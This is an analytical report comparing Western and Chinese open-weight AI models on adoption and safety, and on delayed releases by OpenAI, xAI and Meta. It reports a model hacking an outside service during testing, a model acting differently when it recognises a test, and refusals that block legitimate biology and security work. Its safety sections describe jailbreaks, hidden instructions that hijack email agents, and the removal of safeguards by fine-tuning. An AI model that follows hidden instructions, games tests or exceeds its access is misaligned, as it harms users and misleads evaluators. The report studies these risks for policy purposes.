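- **Influence on standards.** Luong thinks American companies could keep a narrow technical lead and still lose the ability to set the standards and norms for AI. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same argument about Chinese standards becoming entrenched.
- **Security of supply.** The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. It points out that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.
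- **Access for research.** Lambert and Brand consider open models crucial to researchers, who need weights to study how a model works. Without good Western ones, more of this research will depend on Chinese companies' decisions about what to publish.

The worry about supply is more convincing for future models than for current ones. If China imposed a ban, American users would still have working copies of current models, but these would slowly become outdated. Users would then need a Western replacement, and it would help if one already existed.

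The evidence on standards is weaker. Luong points out that DeepSeek-R1 popularised large "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing by using only part of the model for each word, and that this design is now normal in frontier models. But closed developers can adopt a published technique whether or not anyone downloads the weights. Meta's earlier popularity did not protect it either, since DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama.

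### What happened to Llama

Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after it published Llama 3.1. Developers began moving to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 after its release in September. In December, DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Llama received 37.4% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was among the ten most used. A release delay can't explain this decline, because Meta published Llama 4's weights on launch day in April, the same month that Alibaba released Qwen3.

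Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects, in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, that Chinese models spread mainly because they were the smartest open models available. He treats licences, sizes and documentation as secondary. A Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Arena.

The range of model sizes was probably more than a secondary reason for the move. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Alibaba released Qwen3 in sizes from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, while the smaller of the two Llama 4 models Meta published had 109 billion. Someone with an ordinary laptop could run the smaller Qwen3 models but neither Llama 4 model.

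Alibaba and other Chinese developers also released models more often, with fewer restrictions on what users could do. Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that organisations tend to lose users quickly when they stop improving their models. Meta had stopped updating Llama by the end of 2025.

Other Western developers also published promptly. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Mistral kept publishing models, but Lambert and Brand found that neither kept up with Qwen's growth.

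However, quality and delay overlap as explanations. Throughout 2025, American companies had closed models that were better than any Chinese open model. Chinese models could be the best open models only because those companies kept their weights private. If OpenAI had published its best model soon after launch, developers looking for the most capable open weights would have had an American option.

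If users simply choose the best open model, each day that a leading developer delays release for protection is one less day in first place. A developer with a 93-day lead over every open rival will have the best open model for 93 days if it publishes at once, and for 63 days if it waits 30. After 93 days, waiting adds no protection and publishing no longer wins first place, while the developer's weights keep getting older. A developer that is already behind, as Amazon was with Ergo, can't win first place by publishing early, but its model will look worse the longer it waits.

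A company can hold back its largest model and still compete for most downloads by publishing small models promptly. Google already does something like this with Gemini and Gemma, and its models have the most derivatives after Qwen. That total may include much older Google models, so it isn't clear how many of the derivatives are based on Gemma.

### How hard it is to switch

A lab loses much less by releasing late if developers can easily change models. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel doubts that China could steer AI development through widespread use of its models. He contrasts language models with operating systems, where moving from Windows to Linux meant rewriting nearly everything. He adds that American companies host the leading Chinese models in American data centres, so the Chinese developers don't see the data or earn anything from that use.

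Switching models is easiest for an app that sends text to a hosted model and gets text back. On OpenRouter, users can often switch by selecting another model, and traffic has shifted quickly even between Chinese companies. DeepSeek's share of open-model traffic there fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. A model that Xiaomi released in December reached 27.2% by January. App developers who left DeepSeek for Xiaomi that quickly might also leave Xiaomi for an American company.

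A company with its own fine-tuned model has more work to do. It can usually reuse its training data, but it has to train and test the new model and fix whatever no longer works. The House Homeland Security Committee says replacing a model can take months, but Luong writes that developers can adapt a good open model to their needs in days. If she is right, starting again from a different model shouldn't take long either, which weakens her argument about the feedback loop. Both estimates may be right for different users, such as a start-up with one fine-tuned chatbot and a bank that has to recheck every system.

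Other evidence suggests that users' habits last for years. In May 2026, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters was still Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. Some of those downloads are surely automated, but that is also a kind of lock-in, since nobody has changed the software. Lambert expects Qwen's advantage to take a year or more to undo. South Korean developers changed faster, more than doubling the share of their models built on Chinese bases between 2025 and 2026. Most of those developers had previously built on American models, which weakens the idea that users are permanently settled by the time a late release arrives.

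Tools may be harder to replace than models. In a Hudson Institute article, Jason Hsu calls for American companies to work with the makers of popular serving software so that open models run well on American hardware. He says China is trying to build a complete set of tools around Huawei's chips. If users came to depend on those tools, a better American model alone might not bring them back.

### Western releases that won users

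OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the best evidence that a Western developer can release models late and still attract users. OpenAI published them in August 2025, days after Chinese models had taken the lead in total downloads. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the next most popular model with 100 to 250 billion parameters, from Mistral, had 6.1 million. The smaller gpt-oss-20b led its size group with 68.3 million, ahead of two Qwen models with 37.6 million and 34.1 million.

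Early enthusiasm explains at most part of this. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, had 19 times as many after two weeks and 11 times as many after two months. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese company, started with four times as many but had fewer than the tenth-ranked model after three months.

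These results also suggest that customers don't choose models on quality alone. At the end of 2025, Lambert judged gpt-oss-120b slightly less capable than an earlier MiniMax model, M2. Customers may have trusted OpenAI's name, preferred an American supplier or found the model's size convenient.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models won a large group of users but didn't reverse the overall trend. China's lead in total downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. Alibaba kept adding users with its dozens of models, and Qwen's share of new derivatives was still rising six months after OpenAI's release.

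OpenAI made gpt-oss for open release, so its success doesn't show what would happen if a company published a frontier model's weights several months after launch. Meta's Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, is closer to that case, but these counts are too early to show whether it has drawn developers back from Qwen.

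## Whether Western open models are safer than Chinese ones

Delaying a release may itself reduce safety. If a Western open model is safer than the Chinese models people would otherwise use, anyone who would have switched to it goes without the added safety until its release. The loss depends on how much safer the model is and how many people would have switched. A company that already runs gpt-oss or another older Western model would miss only the improvement over that model.

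Suppose 1,000 companies let a Chinese open model handle their email, and attackers take over 6% of these systems in six months. A new Western model would lower that rate to 1%, and 400 of the companies would switch to it as soon as it was released. Releasing it would prevent 20 takeovers in six months, so a three-month delay would allow about ten. These numbers are invented, but the real harm from a delay would also depend on how many companies would switch, how much safer the new model is, and how long the delay lasts.

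"Safer" can mean at least four things:

- The published model refuses harmful requests.
- Its safeguards are hard to remove.
- When it works as an agent, using tools such as email or a web browser, it ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads.
- It is free from censorship, political bias and hidden behaviour, such as acting differently when it recognises a test.

American closed models have done better than Chinese open models in most public tests of refusals and hijacking. These results are much weaker evidence about American open models, because the developer of a closed model runs filters on its own servers, and these filters don't come with the weights.

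### Refusing harmful requests

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is one of the few public comparisons to include an American open model. It tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

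The 8% combines four models, so gpt-oss may have responded to a larger share of the requests. But if the four counted equally, gpt-oss responded to at most 32%, even if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12% for the American models. So the leading American open model in 2025 was probably much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's.

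CAISI's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department had an obvious interest in the result, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%.

At least one Chinese developer has since done better. In July 2026, CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks from known software flaws. UK AISI and CAISI found the same weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop such attacks or to break into a simulated network.

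GLM-5.2 probably behaved differently in the two tests because of how CAISI framed the requests. Security staff build attacks to test their own systems, so a request to build one doesn't reveal a bad purpose. A criminal could get GLM-5.2's help by not stating the purpose. Framing may also explain why GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's tests, where, according to The Next Web, it refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

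CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones. The American models were all closed, and CAISI left on the safeguards outside the model, including programs that screen conversations on dangerous topics. It ran the Chinese models without such safeguards, as someone with a downloaded copy would. The test fairly compares what each kind of user gets, but it can't show whether an American company's weights would be safer once published.

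Filters outside the model can account for a large part of a closed model's refusals. *BioTIER* (2026) introduced a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with some biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and others that it should answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) compared repeated runs of the test and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone from refusing 46% of the high-risk questions to 74%. At first the model declined in its own words, but later nearly all the refusals came from a filter that blocked the response. SecureBio took this as a sign of a new or stricter filter, not a change in the model.

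*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rare result on the same test for a Western open model, Reflection AI's, which was asked each question three times. The table compares this model with two closed models that SecureBio tested in autumn 2026.

| Model | Access | High-risk questions refused | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | about 80% | 97–99% |
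| Beam | open | 64.6% | 97.2% |

Beam had the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison, and it answered nearly as many benign questions as the others. So a company can publish the weights of a model with better refusals than most without making it much less useful. But Beam still did not refuse about a third of the questions that SecureBio thinks it should have. These results also come from Reflection AI, which makes Beam.

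A model's age and size complicate any comparison between countries. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, whose refusal rates range from under 10% to almost 100%, and many of those with the lowest rates are old or small. Comparing a new American model with a Chinese one from the year before could make country of origin look more important than it is.

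None of these tests covers the newest open models. No outside evaluator appears to have published a comparison of refusals by Muse Spark Open, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta reports that its additional safety training gave Muse Spark Open "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but its launch post contains no figures.

### Resisting hijacking

If a company uses an agent to sort incoming email and answer routine questions, an attacker can send an email telling it to forward the company's passwords. Honest users have no reason to weaken their agent's resistance to such instructions, so this kind of safety is more likely than refusals to last once the weights are public.

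In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. We can't infer how often this happened from the ratio alone, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%. It is also unclear whether CAISI included gpt-oss among the frontier models in this comparison.

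GLM-5.2 did far better in CAISI's 2026 test, which used a simulated office. CAISI hid instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make each model carry out four harmful tasks. For each combination, it first looked for the most effective of 31 public attacks and then used that attack in new scenarios. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open models, all of them Chinese, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test covered only one harmful task and one hiding place.

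The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a Chinese developer can publish a model that resists at least the well-known attacks. A Western developer can't assume that its model would protect users better just because DeepSeek's did badly in 2025. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card (a document describing a model and its testing) for Meta's smaller open model, lists resistance to hidden instructions among its safety policies. To find out whether Meta's models resist them better than GLM-5.2 does, someone would have to run the same attacks on both.

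The results also don't show how safe a finished product is. A company can require a person to approve each outgoing payment or prevent the agent from reading passwords. These precautions work with any model, although a company may be less likely to take them if it believes its model is safe.

### Political content and hidden behaviour

American and Chinese models differ most clearly in how they handle Chinese politics. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

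How much Chinese models' censorship affects users depends on their language. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Someone who uses Kimi to write software in English may never notice, but a news service that uses it for Chinese readers could spread the party's views without meaning to.

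These tests check for one government's positions. They can't show whether American models have political biases of their own, or whether a model writes worse code for some users than for others.

Chinese regulation may help explain why some Chinese models are strict about politics but lax about hacking. Graham Webster of Stanford said China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Özcan and colleagues likewise write that China's 2023 generative AI measures focus on matters such as content control and intellectual property, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for new abilities.

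Hidden behaviour is harder to test for because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes this problem in a Western model, the closed Muse Spark. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta's follow-up found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or to the decision to launch.

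If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will look better than its ordinary behaviour. Such evaluation awareness doesn't mean that the model has a harmful purpose. Chinese models might also behave better when they recognise a test, and CAISI's tests of refusals and hijacking don't measure whether they do.

Published weights allow some additional checks. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) proposes comparing a model's response to a biology question, such as a refusal, with the model's internal activity. A large mismatch could mean that the refusal is superficial. Outsiders can do this with a Western or Chinese open model, but normally not with a closed one. With the necessary skill and hardware, a user who distrusts a Chinese developer can therefore investigate its open model more thoroughly than an American closed one.

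### Which safeguards survive publication

Users can remove trained refusals from Western open models too, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4, which the Financial Times and the company Alice tested. The refusal rates above therefore apply only to the models before users modify them. CAISI describes its own results for open models as a lower bound, because it tried to get past the safeguards only by rewording prompts.

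Closed models also have weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed model's developer can update its filters for everyone at once, both to block jailbreaks and to loosen filters that are too strict. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign biology questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

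Filtering the training data is one of the more promising alternatives because it leaves a model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal, whereas a model trained to refuse may still have that knowledge. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that undoing filtering often takes much more computing than undoing later safety training. According to UK AISI, earlier work on language models suggests that filtering can reduce ability in one area while leaving most other abilities intact. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can publish weights safely.

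Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well data filtering works for ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in proteins roughly as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting the structure of viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but almost as good with other proteins. The loss was concentrated in viruses that infect humans and grew with model size.

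However, the team undid this protection by fine-tuning the models on the missing virus families, which restored the lost performance. Restoring the larger models cost more, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time.

We can't apply that price directly to a general-purpose model. Muse Spark Open has about 270 times as many parameters as the largest ESM-2 model in the study, and restoring a chatbot's knowledge of a subject may take different data. Someone would also need to get that data and know how to use it. Filtering may therefore stop a person who can only download a model and type questions, but only delay a well-equipped laboratory. Still, the result weakens the case for treating filtered weights as permanently safe.

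Both Western and Chinese developers filter training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describes filtering as the method that developers of open biological models such as Evo 2 rely on to prevent misuse. Meta lists it among the safeguards of its closed model Muse Spark. Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this only modestly lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test. Developers can filter without delaying release, but they have to decide to do so before training, because applying it to a finished model means training the model again.

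Companies that host a model can also add their own safeguards. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open model from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A host could place a filter like this in front of a Chinese model, which would reduce the safety advantage of switching to a Western one, although someone running a private copy can leave the filter out.

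### What developers publish about safety

Western developers often, but not always, tell the public more about their safety work than Chinese ones. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The paper acknowledges that both companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders can only trust their judgment.

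Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. CAISI says Z.ai also reported no results for safeguards, agent security or hacking ability. GLM-5.2's good result against hijacking shows that a developer can do useful safety work without publicising it. But a company choosing a model would have had little evidence of that work until CAISI's report in July, three weeks after the release.

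Meta published a model card with Muse Spark Open and said the model had met its safety framework's thresholds for release. It promised to publish a full evaluation report later. Because the open weights came out first, a reader who finds a serious problem in the report can no longer prevent their release.

Meta disclosed less in 2025. Özcan and colleagues point out that the company released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publish one. They also found that France's Mistral had published only a framework for screening users' inputs, with no further testing of what its models could do. In its launch post, Amazon compares Ergo with seven other open models on coding, science and office work, but not on refusals or hijacking.

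More disclosure helps customers choose and lets other researchers look for mistakes. Disclosure alone doesn't make a model safer, and a company may publish only the tests on which its model did well. Özcan and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot verify whether a company has followed its framework or whether the framework works.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Ordinary users benefit when they switch to a safer model. If Muse Spark Open resists hijacking better than the model a company uses now, switching protects that company even if every other model stays available.

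A model's skills matter much more than its refusal rate to a determined attacker, who can choose the least guarded model that is good enough for the job or remove a better model's refusals. Publishing a well-guarded Western model doesn't take away any of the attacker's existing options. It may add one, if the model is better at something dangerous than every other open model once its refusals are removed.

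Casual misusers fall in between. Someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse may give up after a refusal, so it matters which model is built into the apps most people use. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues in The Next Web's report that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

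Refusals can also send legitimate users to Chinese models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a technique used in clinical metagenomics, the study of genetic material in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open models answered, and an expert colleague gave the best reports from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at biology.

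Defenders have the same problem when a model refuses to discuss attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more, but Papadatos considers this claim overstated. A Western open model that refused most security work might be safer by CAISI's measures but be of little use to a company under attack.

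The safety case for publishing promptly is strongest for a model that protects its users well but is no better at dangerous tasks than the open models already available. Delaying it would withhold that protection from ordinary users without denying attackers any new capability. If a model is clearly ahead in a dangerous skill, its good refusals are a weak reason to publish it sooner, because the people most likely to misuse that skill are also the most likely to remove its refusal training.

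## Western developers that opened weights late: OpenAI, xAI and Meta

OpenAI, xAI and Meta have all published weights later than they could have, or later than they said they would. By then, people could already download Chinese models that scored as well or better on many tests. The table shows what each company held back and for how long.

| Model | First offered | Weights published | Release lag | Chinese models already open |
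|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | the same day | none, but two postponements | Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | 2024 | August 2025 | more than 7 months | Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1, GLM-4.5 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | not published | – | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | not published | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
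| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | by mid-October 2026 | undecided | – | – |

### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss twice

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. The company first aimed for June. That month Altman postponed the launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reported. He never explained what it was, and he didn't mention safety.

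On 12 July, days before the new launch date, Altman announced a second postponement, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, who wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired. Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 the same week.

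OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks after the July date and well within Altman's original deadline. Strictly speaking, the model had no release lag, because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone before that day, but postponing a launch also keeps weights from the public, so the same reasoning applies.

### Testing the worst that an attacker could do

Developers of open models had usually tested how often the published version refused harmful requests. Those tests are little guide to what an attacker could do by retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

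They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material to practise on. Debugging laboratory work was its weakest skill, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. They compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold for biology, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

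| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on the stages of making a biological threat | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
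| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better than all three |

For the last test, which was new, scientists wrote out 52 protocols from their own laboratories that were not available online, then described mistakes and the failed experiments they would cause. Every model scored below the level OpenAI had set from the results of 12 experts.

The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, but its improvement on professional-level ones was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional ones. Most of its failures had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising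 approaches too soon.

Those are general weaknesses, and developers have since reduced them. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in July 2026. The hacking results therefore describe gpt-oss in 2025 and shouldn't reassure anyone about a model released now. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

The study's comparison could be biased in both directions. The team didn't fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. An attacker could also try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out, but that might not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology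 data and did about as well on the biology tests, which suggests that the filtering hadn't removed much ability.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, an evaluation organisation, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model couldn't have seen in training. OpenAI declined to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

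### How rivals' models entered OpenAI's decision

OpenAI based its decision first on its fixed thresholds. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b didn't reach the High threshold in any category, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned versions didn't either.

OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, even if the model stayed below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do little after publishing weights. They found that some other open model scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss on most biology tests, and that the release might add a small amount of new capability. These findings "contributed to our decision" to publish. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk add up.

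New open models made the question easier to answer while OpenAI was still testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Three to five points might not have counted as a significant advance anyway, and OpenAI hasn't said what it would have done without the new models.

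A developer can therefore lower its model's marginal risk by waiting for someone else to publish a similar model. The model is as dangerous as before, but it adds less to what people already have. This is a reason to be suspicious of a company that delays, repeats the comparison and reports a better result, unless it also tests against a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did.

By the earlier formula, the three-week postponement gained little time on most of the biology tests, because rivals reached a similar level before or during it. It may have gained the full three weeks on troubleshooting unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was ahead of every open model tested. This study lacks the data for the same calculation on hacking, because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 there.

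OpenAI doesn't appear to have opened any of its frontier models since. It already treated ChatGPT agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology, so a similar model would have failed the test gpt-oss passed.

### xAI's promises about Grok

xAI publishes a model when it has a better one to sell. It opened Grok 1 in March 2024. In early 2025, TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* described Musk's plan to open each Grok model after completing the next. The company unveiled Grok 3 that February but didn't publish its predecessor's weights until late August, six months later.

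Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, although its files are labelled Grok 2, and described it as xAI's best model of 2024. xAI had first offered it that year, so the weights came out more than seven months later. By then, Chinese models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were the leading open models, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. OpenAI had also released gpt-oss nearly three weeks before xAI's release.

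The delay could have postponed public access to open weights this capable only until another open model caught up with Grok 2.5, which probably happened by January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. For the remaining seven months, xAI was withholding a weaker model than people could already download.

Grok 2.5 seems to have attracted little interest when its weights were released. At one point xAI's page on Hugging Face showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month, seven fine-tuned versions and no hosting company offering the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had tens of millions of downloads within a year. Possible reasons include Grok 2.5's age, its size (268 billion parameters, more than twice as many as gpt-oss-120b) and its much stricter licence. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, commercial users have to follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use the model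 to train other large AI models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions.

xAI also published only the finished model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records no training code, no information about the data and no weights from before the final stages of training, which researchers often prefer to work with.

When Musk announced the release, he said xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, which meant February 2026, but xAI missed that date. That month someone asked Musk on X about making Grok 3 open, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that xAI still hadn't published the weights a year after the promise. That page only summarises a Reddit discussion, but many people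 were waiting for the weights and would have noticed a release. There is no sign of one since.

Users who planned around the six-month promise were worse off than if Musk had said nothing, because they could have started in August 2025 with one of the models already available. A company that announces a date and misses it makes a delay more harmful, because some people will have waited. If xAI published Grok 3 now, 22 months after introducing it, it would be hard to find anyone the wait had protected.

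### Meta closes Muse Spark, then opens a version of it

Meta had been the best-known Western publisher of open weights until it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In May, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, called the model unsuitable for open release. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, also as a closed model, without mentioning open weights. Five days later, it promised to release that version's weights.

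Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons in a 6,500-word essay, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He attached a list of requests to the US government. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

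Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, adds that Meta gives up less than its rivals when it publishes weights, because it earns its money from advertising while they sell access to models. Meta also doesn't pay for requests that customers run on their own computers. It does lose the chance to learn from how people use the downloaded models. Because Meta changed its policy within five days, Patience doubts that the change was planned and thinks Meta was responding to something. He works for a consultancy with many technology clients and offers no inside evidence, but the incentives he describes are real.

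Patience also noticed that Wang had promised only "an open weight version" of Muse Spark 1.2, which left Meta room to hold something back. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks after promising a release in the "coming weeks" and 71 days after first offering Muse Spark 1.2.

At least some of that time went into the extra safety training, which PyTorch describes as preparation for use without the filters around the hosted model. Meta had reason to be careful, because Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside service during testing, although a contractor had left test systems online with their safeguards switched off. Meta hasn't said how long the extra training took or whether it caused the delay. Its launch post doesn't describe a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer tries to undo the safety training and make the model dangerous.

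During the same weeks, Meta introduced better models: Muse Spark 1.3 and the still stronger Muse Wonder, which is closed. It introduced Muse Wonder days before it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, so the model it gave away was no longer its best.

In Meta's own results, three Chinese open models had also moved ahead of Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Meta built the model for coding and this kind of work. Even in August, Meta had no lead over Kimi K3 in general ability, so the 71-day delay didn't postpone public access to that level of ability.

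Two of the model's features might be exceptions. It can interpret sound and video as well as text and images, and Meta calls it the first model in its class to run on a desktop. If no earlier open model had these features, the delay kept them from private users for up to 71 days. Neither is known to be especially useful for causing serious harm, apart from helping someone avoid a host's monitoring.

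The delay shortened Meta's time as the leading American developer of open models. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model to date, but Amazon's Ergo took that position on Raschka's index on 1 December, 47 days after Muse Spark Open's release. If Meta had published the weights on 5 August, it could have led for 118 days. Some developers who chose another American model during the ten-week delay would probably have chosen Meta's, although nobody has counted them.

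### The undecided weights of Muse Spark 1.3

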